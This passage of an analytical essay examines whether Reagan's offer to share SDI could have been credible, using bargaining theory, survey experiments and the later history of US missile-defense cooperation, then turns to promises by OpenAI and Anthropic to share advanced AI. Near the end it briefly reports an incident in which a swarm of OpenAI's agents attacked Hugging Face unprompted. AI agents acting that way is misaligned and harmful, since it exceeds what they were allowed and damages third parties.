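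The smaller meeting is probably better evidence of what Gorbachev feared, because there he was explaining why the Soviet side had to make concessions, while at the Politburo he was defending a summit that had failed. But he was talking about the whole arms race, not just SDI. Podvig could be right that the programs against SDI cost little, and Gorbachev could still have worried about what the next ones would cost. The two sources also come from different offices, and Kataev worked on the defense industry, where officials had no interest in asking whether the country could afford the programs.

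The Politburo notes are not a verbatim transcript, and Chernyaev wrote down what struck him as important, so an aside about Reagan's offer could be missing from either source. The memoirs may understate how much SDI worried Soviet officials. Podvig observes that officials looking back usually insist that they saw its limits very early and never changed policy because of it, and then admit that it caused serious concern. After their country collapsed, they had good reason to deny that Reagan had frightened them. Korniyenko published his memoir with Marshal Akhromeyev, the former chief of the Soviet General Staff, in 1992. The question Korniyenko put to Shultz and McFarlane in 1985 is safer evidence of his doubts about Reagan's successors, because an American wrote it down when the offer was still open.

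## What theory and experiments say about such promises

When Korniyenko asked in 1985 whether the next president would reason as Reagan did, he was raising what political scientists call a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that a state may be unable to bind itself to an agreement because no higher authority can enforce it, and the state may later have a reason to break it. If the other side expects this, it may reject an agreement that would have left both better off.

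Powell built on Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. One answer is poor information, because each side has reason to misrepresent its own strength and aims. If Gorbachev had merely misjudged Reagan, better information would have helped. But two governments can know everything about each other and still face a commitment problem, because one of them may later want to break its promise.

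### When a leader keeps its word

Suppose that on the day the promise falls due, sharing the technology is worth S to the leader, keeping a monopoly is worth M, and breaking the promise carries a penalty P. The leader shares only if

S ≥ M − P

The penalty is whatever the leader loses by reneging, such as trade, allies, votes at home or the follower's cooperation on other matters.

An invented example shows how a leader can break a promise it made honestly. When the leader makes the promise, it expects sharing to be worth 50, a monopoly 60 and the penalty for breaking the promise 20. Breaking it would be worth only 40, so the leader expects to share. Ten years later the technology works better than anyone predicted. The monopoly is now worth 90 and the penalty has dropped to 5, so breaking the promise is worth 85, and the leader breaks it.

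The further ahead a technology puts the leader, the more the leader gives up by sharing it. The penalty for breaking a promise to share also shrinks, because punishing a country requires some power over it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, call this the power shift problem. Penalties that look heavy today may seem trivial to a state that has pulled far ahead of everyone who might impose them. Under Reagan's plan, by the time the United States had to share its defense, the Soviet Union would have scrapped its missiles and the United States would have been behind a shield.

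S can also rise. Reagan's appeal to self-interest at Reykjavik amounts to claiming that S is larger than M, in which case no penalty is needed. But the follower has to guess how a future leader will weigh S against M.

Powell worked out that a follower who sees the shift in power coming will settle, while it is still strong, only for at least as much as it could lock in by using its strength now. The rising side can promise that much, but it will want to renege later if the shift is large and fast enough.

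A simplified version of his argument has two countries dividing 100 units of income in each of two decades. A war now would give the follower a 60 percent chance of taking everything but would destroy a tenth of the income, so the follower can expect 54 a decade from fighting, or 108 in all. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first decade. In the second, the leader will concede only what the follower could expect from fighting then. If the follower's chance of winning has fallen to 20 percent, that is 18, and peace gives it up to 118 in all. If its chance has fallen to 5 percent, that is 4.5, and peace gives it at most 104.5, so nothing the leader can offer today would make peace the better choice for the follower.

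Soviet leaders were not going to start a war over SDI, but they could lock in their missile force and the limits on American testing. Gorbachev's stubborn demand that SDI testing stay in the laboratory makes sense because a limit on testing would have slowed the shift in power. Powell finds the same mechanism when two states bargain over something that affects their future strength, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. Missiles and missile defenses plainly affect it too.

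### The follower's bet

The follower has to choose before it knows what the leader will do. Suppose it gains 40 if it disarms and the leader shares, loses 100 if it disarms and the leader does not, and gets nothing if it refuses. If p is the probability that the leader shares, the expected value of disarming is 40p − 100(1 − p). Disarming is better than refusing only when p is more than 100/140, or about 71 percent, so a follower can be right to refuse even if it thinks the leader will probably keep its promise.

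On the Reykjavik timetable, which ran to the end of 1996, two later administrations would have had to keep the promise. If each keeps it with probability 0.8, the chance of delivery is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and disarming has an expected value of −10.4. If sharing were delayed past the January 1997 inauguration, a third administration could refuse, and at the same reliability the chance would fall to 51 percent. With two successors, each would have to be about 85 percent reliable to reach the threshold. All these figures assume that Reagan was completely sincere.

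The threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. If scrapping the missiles on both sides cut the loss from a broken promise to 30, a 43 percent chance of the promise being kept would be enough. But the Soviets had reason to place little value on an American shield, because their engineers expected to be able to defeat one cheaply. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the threshold rises to 91 percent. With no gain, the follower has no reason to disarm, even if the promise is certain to be kept.

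Negotiators often try to solve this by splitting the exchange into steps. Suppose there are ten equal steps, in each of which the follower gains 4 or loses 10. The threshold for each step is still 10/14, or 71 percent, so no single step is a better bet than the whole deal. But a follower that stops at the first failure can lose only 10 on it.

Splitting the exchange into parts also lets the follower learn whether the leader will keep its promise. Suppose there is a 64 percent chance that the leader will deliver all ten parts and a 36 percent chance that it will fail at the first. On its own, the first step has an expected value of −1.04 for the follower. But if the leader delivers, the follower knows that it will deliver the rest and can collect nine more gains. The expected value of the whole series is 0.64 × 40 − 0.36 × 10, or 22, compared with −10.4 for a single exchange with the same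 leader.

A dishonest leader could deliver the early parts and cheat later. With ten equal steps, this would not hurt the follower much, because it would already have received most of the gains. But missiles and shields do not come in equal steps. A country that goes from 1,000 warheads to 900 gives up very little, while one that scraps its last 100 can no longer retaliate. Half the design of a shield might not stop any missiles. If the last step brings 4 and risks 60, the threshold for that step is 94 percent, and a leader that intends to cheat has every reason to keep its promises until then.

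### What an offer reveals

To estimate the chance of delivery, the follower first has to judge whether the leader is sincere. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an offer should count. Suppose the follower starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that the leader is sincere, and that sincere and insincere leaders would each make the offer 90 percent of the time. Once it hears the offer, the chance that the leader is sincere is

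(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

The offer is cheap talk, meaning the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so anybody can make it and the follower's beliefs don't change. If only 20 percent of insincere leaders would make the offer, the same calculation puts the chance that the leader is sincere at 66 percent. Repetition doesn't help unless insincere leaders would tire of it sooner than sincere ones, so Reagan gained little by making his offer seven times in one session at Geneva.

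Reagan's offer carried some political risk. It gave Mondale a line of attack and alarmed some of Reagan's own officials, so a president who meant to keep the shield might have decided not to make it. If 70 percent of insincere presidents would have made it anyway, the follower's belief that the leader is sincere rises from 30 to about 36 percent. The pledge to delay deployment was a weaker signal, because American officials privately thought it would not hurt the program. The best evidence that Reagan was sincere is how often he raised the idea in secret meetings, but Gorbachev could not see it.

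Even if the follower had come to trust Reagan much more, it would still have had to worry about his successors. A follower that is 66 percent sure Reagan is sincere, and thinks there is a 64 percent chance that the next two administrations will keep a sincere promise, should put the chance of delivery at 42 percent. Patell and Guest describe a related problem they call type shift, in which a government's aims can change because new people take office or because the same people want more once they have the power to get it.

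### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can do better than cheap talk. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by spending something now, such as by mobilizing troops. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats the first as a form of commitment and the second as a form of signaling, and notes that scholars had often confused the two. Tying hands raises P and so changes what the leader will want to do, whereas sinking costs doesn't change S, M or P and can only change the follower's opinion of them.

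In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) added two more mechanisms by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does next.

| | The sender pays whatever it does | The cost depends on what the sender does |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Sunk cost: building a military base in a country it promises to defend | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it carries out a threat of war |
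| Later | Installment cost: running the base for years | Tied hands: public anger if it backs down |

With a reducible cost, the sender spends money or effort in advance and recovers some of it by following through. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it reduced the losses the country would suffer in one, which made the threat of war easier to believe. For a promise to share, the equivalent would be a deposit that the leader gets back on delivery.

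Quek designed the scheme mainly for threats, and part of it works badly for promises of restraint. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state will willingly pay a sunk cost to seem restrained, because it has more to gain from being left alone until it is dominant. In the earlier numbers, a sincere leader that gets its deal ends up with 50 and an insincere one with 85. Both would pay 40 to be believed, but only the insincere one would pay 60, so a large sunk cost could even suggest that the leader is insincere. Installment costs have the same defect, because the leader pays them whether or not it shares.

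That leaves costs that depend on the leader's later conduct, and these must be large. If a monopoly is worth 90 to the leader and sharing is worth 50, the penalty for breaking the promise must still be at least 40 when the promise falls due.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied how states reassure each other through gestures that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would lose too much by making. Releasing SDI research early could have been such a gesture. A president who planned to share would have given up only what he meant to hand over later, but one who planned to keep a monopoly would have lost part of it. Early release would also have left less to withhold when the time came to share.

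### Experiments on belief

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by having people read short invented scenarios and rate how far they believe one of the countries. Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. All of them read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

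| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat more believable than no cost, except with installments, where the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. Quek relates this to Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted gesture may show a lack of resolve. If the same is true of promises, small concessions would have done little for Reagan's credibility.

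However, the average ratings in the first column range from 3.11 to 4.45, even though X bore no cost in any of those four groups. That gap is much wider than the 0.46 points that high tied-hands costs added. Respondents were presumably reacting to the wording. Quek assigned the cost levels at random, so the comparisons across each row are sound, but the table is poor evidence about which kind of cost works best.

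In the sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of those who read about a free threat found it credible. Nobody rated X without a threat, so we can't tell from this figure whether the threat changed anyone's mind. In earlier experiments using signaling games with incentives, Quek found that receivers were equally likely to give way with or without a sunk-cost signal.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, came closer to Reagan's problem by studying a promise of restraint. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. In their scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and says it wants peaceful relations afterward. The researchers varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had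 kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed for more.

Respondents then judged whether China would leave American forces in the region alone if Washington gave in. On a five-point scale, Chinese military superiority lowered their confidence that it would by 0.18 points, and a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. Superiority also made China's threat 0.40 points more believable. Both effects on confidence were statistically significant but small. Superiority accounted for less than one percent of the variation in answers, and the record of restraint for about two percent.

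The result for power is what we would expect from the inequality. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes a similar tension as an "assurance dilemma", in which whatever a government does to strengthen its threats weakens its assurance that it will hold back if the other side complies. Reagan's advisers valued SDI as leverage over Moscow, and the better it worked as leverage, the harder it was to present as a future gift. The result for restraint suggests that Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT limits five months before Reykjavik was badly timed.

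Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, saw a weakness in this experiment. In the version where China broke its deal with Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents might have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. To separate the two effects, in May 2024 he gave 1,515 American adults a scenario in which either China or Japan announces a massive military buildup. Only half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint.

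Learning of the broken commitment reduced belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. People apparently judge a rival's broken promise more harshly than an ally's, which is discouraging for promises between adversaries. But when Takei measured the damage in other ways, such as willingness to work with the government that broke its commitment, only three of eight results were significant, and the damage was no longer greater for China than for Japan. He also leaves open whether the prospect of a damaged reputation makes a promise more believable when it is made, which is what a follower weighing an offer needs to know.

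Voters at home are the other possible source of a penalty. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested whether Americans punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Takei reports that they found greater disapproval, but that his own later replication did not. Foreigners do seem to notice such penalties. In a survey experiment with 1,404 participants, reported in *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, people in a threatened country recognized that the other side's leader would be penalized at home for backing down. They expected this as much for a dictator as for a democratic leader.

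This argument fits the offer to share missile defense poorly. American voters might well have rewarded a president for refusing to give the Soviet Union a missile shield, so breaking the promise could have brought him a political gain at home instead of a penalty. A Soviet analyst who followed American politics would then have had reason to trust the promise less.

No one in these experiments judged a promise to hand over something valuable, and the respondents were Americans with nothing at stake. The researchers also told them which side was stronger and who had broken which agreement, facts that governments argue about for years. Cebul and colleagues accept that officials tend to think further ahead than the public, but see no reason why power or restraint would affect them in the opposite direction. Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public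 did. That offers some reassurance about individuals but little about a body like the Politburo, whose members wanted to impress their colleagues and faced a defense industry protecting its own programs. The ratings also can't be converted into the probability that a follower needs. A rise of 0.34 points on a five-point scale might raise a government's estimate above 71 percent or leave it far below.

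## What the United States later shared

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia inherited most of the Soviet missiles and wanted to be an American ally. Its president asked for a joint shield within weeks. The two governments discussed working together on missile defense, on and off, for the next two decades, but Russia never received an interceptor. If hostility had been the main obstacle to sharing, the breakup should have made sharing much easier.

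### Yeltsin asks for a joint shield

In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), a smaller system meant to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a few missiles. In September he invited the Soviets to cooperate on it. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, writes that Soviet leaders had always rejected such invitations because they thought no defense would stay limited and did not take American offers of cooperation seriously. This time Gorbachev agreed to talk and suggested that the two countries build joint early warning systems on the ground and in space. The Americans turned this down and offered only to exchange information, according to a Soviet record from November in the Wilson Center's digital archive (1991).

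Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, went further on 31 January 1992, when he told the United Nations Security Council that Russia was ready to "develop, then create and jointly operate" a global defense in place of SDI. The Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Calls for Worldwide Antimissile Defense System* described this as more an idea than a concrete plan. He raised it with Bush at Camp David the next day, but the Americans were not ready to discuss it in detail, according to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (2023). Bush told reporters that they had concluded only that the idea deserved more discussion, according to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1992).

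Yeltsin had financial reasons to ask. Russia's 1992 budget cut weapons purchases by about 80 percent, and its missile makers needed customers. In *A Russian Reversal on SDI*, Lepingwell (1992) thought Russian interest came more from economic concerns than military ones. The Russians hoped for American research money like Israel was getting for its Arrow interceptor, and for technology that Western export controls (CoCom) had kept from them. Much of the Russian military disliked the idea. Marshal Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the former Soviet republics, endorsed it but thought deployment might take five or ten years, because "They hide things and we hide things."

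Lepingwell mentions only one sum of money, up to $50 million that the SDI office was interested in spending on Russian devices and know-how. He saw little risk in this for the Americans, who would not be transferring any technology themselves, but he doubted that Russian politicians would accept such a one-sided arrangement for long.

In June 1992 Bush and Yeltsin signed the *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1992). It set up a high-level group to explore an early warning center, cooperation on missile defense technology, and changes to existing treaties, but neither side promised to deliver anything. By November three teams of experts were at work, according to *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* (Savelyev, 1992), which urged both countries to drop the ABM Treaty.

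In September, though, the Americans had given the high-level group a proposal that would have removed most of the treaty's limits and allowed space-based defenses after ten years. They still sought Russia's consent to deployment, which they needed, but Podvig says the proposal did not mention any of the cooperative measures Russia wanted. Reagan's final text at Reykjavik also left out cooperative measures.

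After Bush lost the November election, Bill Clinton soon turned the program toward defenses against shorter-range missiles, and in July 1993 his administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. He also broke off the talks on a cooperative move to missile defenses, according to *Beware of a U.S.-Russia Deal on Missile Defense* (Spring, 2000), a paper hostile to his policy. At Geneva, a little over seven years before Clinton took office, Korniyenko had doubted that later administrations would think as Reagan's did.

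Clinton wanted less missile defense for the United States too, so he was not cheating anyone. Podvig blames the failure partly on a lack of real American interest in Russian technology and partly on bureaucratic problems that neither side was ready to deal with.

### Two satellites that never flew

One joint project, the Russian-American Observation Satellites program (RAMOS), outlasted these talks. It began in the early 1990s as a plan for two Russian-built satellites carrying instruments from both countries. They would observe the same clouds from different angles to produce a three-dimensional picture. This was useful because warning satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds can cause false alarms, as it did in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist.

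RAMOS was research on sensors, which was much less than a missile shield. FlightGlobal reported that it was planned to cost $344 million, and that there was hope the satellites might lead to a joint, multilayered defense system. The American agency in charge called RAMOS its most significant cooperative effort with Russia. The two teams ran joint experiments using existing satellites and aircraft between 1995 and 1999, according to the technical summary *Russian American Observation Satellite RAMOS*. At one stage the two sides agreed on a smaller version under which Russia would receive American satellite data, according to Aviation Week's *U.S., Russia move ahead on scaled-down RAMOS*.

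The United States canceled RAMOS in 2004, while the teams were still designing the satellites, which they hoped to launch by 2009. A member of the American science team, writing in Drew Ex Machina's *RAMOS the Russian American Observation Satellites*, puts the spending at $120 million over more than a decade and calls the cancellation unilateral. The Missile Defense Agency, which by then ran the American side, said it was considering a broad range of joint projects to replace RAMOS, according to Aviation Week's *U.S., Russia exploring projects to replace RAMOS*, but its next budget request included no replacement. Curt Weldon, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told SpaceNews that this was "very troubling".

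Russia had made cooperation difficult. American officials had warned earlier that they would not support RAMOS alone and that the Russian government had to approve it, according to Aviation Week's *RAMOS dead without Russian support*. But the United States ended the program, and its promise of a substitute lasted less than one budget cycle.

### The schoolhouse north of Moscow

Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warnings of missile launches. The two countries tried this for a few weeks around New Year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary center in Colorado Springs and watched American warning data. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to build a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center. It was to cost $7 million and open by June 2001 in a renovated schoolhouse north of Moscow, according to Nextgov's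 *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

The Americans had an interest in this because a Russian officer who saw a false alarm might recommend launching missiles at the United States, and a second source of data might stop him. Russia needed the help because some of its warning radars were now in other countries. The center would have exchanged information about launches, which reveals far less than the design of a sensor or an interceptor.

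Even so, under the agreement each side would pay only if funds were available and transfer equipment only as its own export laws allowed, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2000). Smaller matters then delayed the center. Fox News reported that, about three years after the 1998 announcement, a Pentagon official said Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. He thought testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled this quickly.

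U.S. and Russian lawyers were still discussing liability in Moscow in June 2008, according to the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The center never opened, even though neither government had decided to keep its data secret and the project cost less than many office buildings.

### NATO and Russia after 2010

The last serious attempt involved NATO, the American-led military alliance. At a summit in Lisbon in November 2010, NATO agreed to build a missile shield for its members and invited Russia to collaborate in planning and operations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO agrees on missile defense shield* (2010). Their joint statement, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), was more limited. NATO and Russia "agreed to discuss pursuing missile defense cooperation", to assess missile threats together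 and to resume some earlier work on defending troops in the field.

Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, wanted a "sectoral" shield, in which Europe would be divided into zones and Russia would shoot down missiles crossing its own zone. A Russian diplomat told the newspaper Kommersant that this would assure Moscow that the shield did not undermine its nuclear forces (quoted by the Belfer Center). NATO preferred two separate systems that exchanged data. James Appathurai, a NATO official, said the allies had a treaty duty to protect each other and could not hand that duty to any partner, "no matter how trusted" (The Moscow Times, 2011).

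This position was reasonable, but it is also a good argument against the version of Reagan's offer in which Americans would have run the shield for both countries. That version would have required Moscow to accept the kind of dependence that NATO refused in 2011, when relations were far better.

Russia also asked for a legal guarantee that NATO would not use the shield against it. The United States planned to deploy hundreds of increasingly capable interceptors by 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls*, and Moscow worried about what the later ones could do. The Americans offered to let the Russians study the shield's technical capabilities, much as Reagan had offered to let the Soviets watch tests. NATO's secretary general dismissed the demand and spoke of "ghosts of the past" (AFP, *Russia says NATO not listening on missile shield*, 2011).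 Other NATO officials said that members' parliaments would never approve a guarantee (The Moscow Times, 2012). They may well have been right, so Reagan's idea of a binding treaty on sharing might also have had trouble in the US Senate.

NATO and Russia held a joint computer exercise in March 2012 but never agreed on a common missile defense system. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine.

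### What allies received

The United States shared more with its allies, though most of them got very little at first. Britain, West Germany, Israel and Italy signed agreements in 1985 and 1986 to take part in SDI research. The agreements let their companies and laboratories compete for American contracts, but did not give the allies a share in any future missile shield. Britain had hoped for a guaranteed $1.5 billion of work, but it got no guarantee and earned a small fraction of that sum.

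Israel gained the most from American sharing. The United States paid about 80 percent of the first stage of Arrow, which intercepts missiles fired from elsewhere in the Middle East, and Israel put it into service in 2000. Israeli crews decide when to fire it, but the United States still has a say in who else can have it. Israel needed American approval to sell a later version to Germany in 2023. The United States has also helped protect Israel with systems it keeps under its own control. American crews have run a missile-tracking radar in the Negev desert since 2008, and in 2024 American soldiers arrived with a battery of their own interceptors.

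Japan began joint research with the United States in 1999, a year after North Korea fired a rocket over it. The two countries later developed a ship-based interceptor together. Japan also bought American interceptors for its destroyers and built Patriot missiles under license.

| Partner | Warning data | Joint research | Finished interceptors | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | A few weeks around New Year 2000 | Sensor experiments, 1995–99 | None | No joint system |
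| Canada | Continuous, through a joint command | Limited | None for long-range missiles | The United States |
| Israel | Yes | Arrow, from the 1980s | Arrow | Israel for Arrow; the United States for its own batteries |
| Japan | Yes | Ship-based interceptor, from 1999 | Bought from the United States or built under license | Japan, for its own |

Israel and Japan later received very advanced equipment from the United States, so Gorbachev's complaint at Geneva about how little technology it shared with its allies was too strong as a prediction. But that equipment was for defending against regional enemies. No ally has been given the large interceptors in Alaska and California that protect the United States against long-range missiles. Interceptors in Japanese hands also don't weaken America's ability to retaliate against anyone, as a Soviet shield would have. What the United States shared with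 allies is therefore weak evidence of what it would have shared with the Soviet Union.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles. The program, now called Golden Dome, may include interceptors in space and so revives much of SDI's ambition. Its official cost was $175 billion when Trump presented it that May, and Reuters reported a rise to $185 billion in March 2026 (Thomas, 2026, *Anduril, Palantir Join Golden Dome Software Effort*). The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the space-based parts alone could cost as much as $542 billion over 20 years.

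Trump has offered Canada a part in the Golden Dome missile defense system. In May 2025 he said that Canada was welcome but had to "pay its fair share", according to TRT World's *Canada in talks with US to join Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defence*. A week later he set the price at $61 billion, or nothing if Canada became the 51st American state, according to TRT World's *Trump says 'Golden Dome' free for Canada if it joins US*. The $61 billion was about 35 percent of the system's announced cost. Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that his government was discussing Golden Dome, but he had already said that Canada was "never for sale".

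Canada is one of America's oldest allies, and for decades its officers have helped run the joint command that watches for missile attacks. Trump's price may have been an opening bid or a taunt, but either way, a president can attach new conditions to a shared defense long after the partner has come to rely on the relationship. Tucker (2026) reports in *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US* that by November 2026 American defense cooperation with Canada was dwindling, and that Canada joined a NATO technology fund as a pointed response.

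Russia and China have responded to Golden Dome much as Moscow responded to SDI. In a joint statement in May 2026, they called it an "obvious threat to strategic stability" and said it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans*. The ABM Treaty had rested on that link. In August Russia's envoy in Geneva said the system included offensive capabilities, whatever the Americans called it, according to RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). Gromyko had told the Politburo much the same about SDI forty years earlier. In October a Foreign Ministry official said the United States would soon put strike weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026).

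Washington may be starting to define the threat more narrowly. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defense against attacks on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states. GPALS had a similarly limited purpose, and Soviet leaders doubted that any such limit would last. Trump has made no public offer to Moscow or Beijing like the one Reagan made to Gorbachev.

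### A promise that never came due

No American president broke Reagan's promise, because its conditions were never met. The United States never built the full SDI system, and both it and Russia still have ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union, to which Reagan made the promise, no longer exists.

The end of the Soviet Union also changed the incentives, so it is hard to infer from the later record what would have come of Reagan's 1986 offer. Russia in 1992 was friendlier, which made sharing less dangerous. But it was also poor and much less frightening, so Washington had less reason to reassure it or to worry about disappointing it. The United States might have shared more with a Soviet Union it still feared, or it might have shared nothing.

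The failure of the joint data center is the hardest to explain away. The center was cheap, exposed few secrets, and would have made Americans safer, so Reagan's argument from self-interest applied to it better than to SDI. Presidents of both countries had endorsed it. It still failed over taxes and liability, and Russia was at least as much to blame as the United States. This is weak evidence about whether Reagan's successors would have wanted to share a missile shield, but better evidence that willingness would not have been enough. A shield would have raised the same legal and bureaucratic problems on a vastly larger scale, along with a military objection that the data center never faced.

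## What AI companies and governments have promised to share

Reagan said what he would share, with which country and sometimes in what year. Promises to share advanced AI are rarely that specific. Most come from companies, and some are really proposals for what governments should do.

### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory. It promised to use any influence it gained over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all". OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and had no such system at the time.

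OpenAI's wording is as open to interpretation as Reagan's talk of "benefits". *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, and treats this as separate from a right to a say in governing it. The paper's possible ways to deliver the benefit include releasing models openly and giving people free access. OpenAI's wording would cover either, although someone who downloads a model can keep it, while free access lasts only until the owner ends it.

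OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would have to keep this promise when it had fallen behind, and would give up its chance of catching up by doing so. It had little to lose in 2018, but it is now one of the most valuable private companies in the world, with investors who paid for that chance.

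The clause's condition may already be close to being met. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was winning the race. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive within one to two years, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI is still competing, but it would be hard to show that it broke its promise. It can deny that Anthropic is ahead or that the odds are better than even, and the two companies have announced no agreement of the kind the clause calls for.

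A rival would struggle to sue because it has no contract. The most likely enforcers are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who reviewed OpenAI's conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025. During that review, OpenAI said its mission would always guide safety decisions. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, from a group that campaigned over the conversion, treats the assistance pledge as surviving with the rest of the charter. An attorney general would still have to prove that a particular rival was safe, well-intentioned and close to success.

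OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but it also had newer principles. In April, its chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". He did not repeat the charter's pledge to stop and assist. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further, but did not commit OpenAI to doing so. Under his last principle, adaptability, OpenAI would update its positions as it learned and be open about when, how and why its principles changed. That openness would help people relying on a promise learn that it had changed, but would not restore what was promised. OpenAI (2026) based its June policy agenda on the same five principles.

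### A lead first, benefits later

The plan closest to Reagan's is the "entente strategy" that Amodei recommended in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would build a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that supported it. Eventually even the adversaries would be better off giving up the competition in return for the same benefits.

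Reagan described much the same order after Reykjavik, but he denied wanting superiority and would have scrapped America's missiles along with the Soviet ones. Amodei's coalition would openly seek superiority and keep it, so a government that accepted the bargain would then depend on the coalition's goodwill.

Amodei loosely compared his idea to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. The program delivered reactors and training, which shows that a country that leads in a dangerous technology can share its peaceful uses. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the supplier countries tightened their terms for everyone.

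Amodei was recommending a policy, and nobody is bound by it. He runs a company, and the coalition does not exist.

Amodei has also revised his views quickly. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the most constructive course was to push for limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. By June, The Decoder reported, he wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down. He cited AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. These are good reasons to change one's mind, but they moved an honest leader's policy this far in eight months, and a promise to share might have to last for years.

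The September plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and in November Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with the evaluators. Giving evaluators this access is a little like Reagan's offer to let Soviet observers watch the tests, except that the evaluators would not come from the rival country. The Chinese government would have to trust an American company's evaluators before their findings could reassure it.

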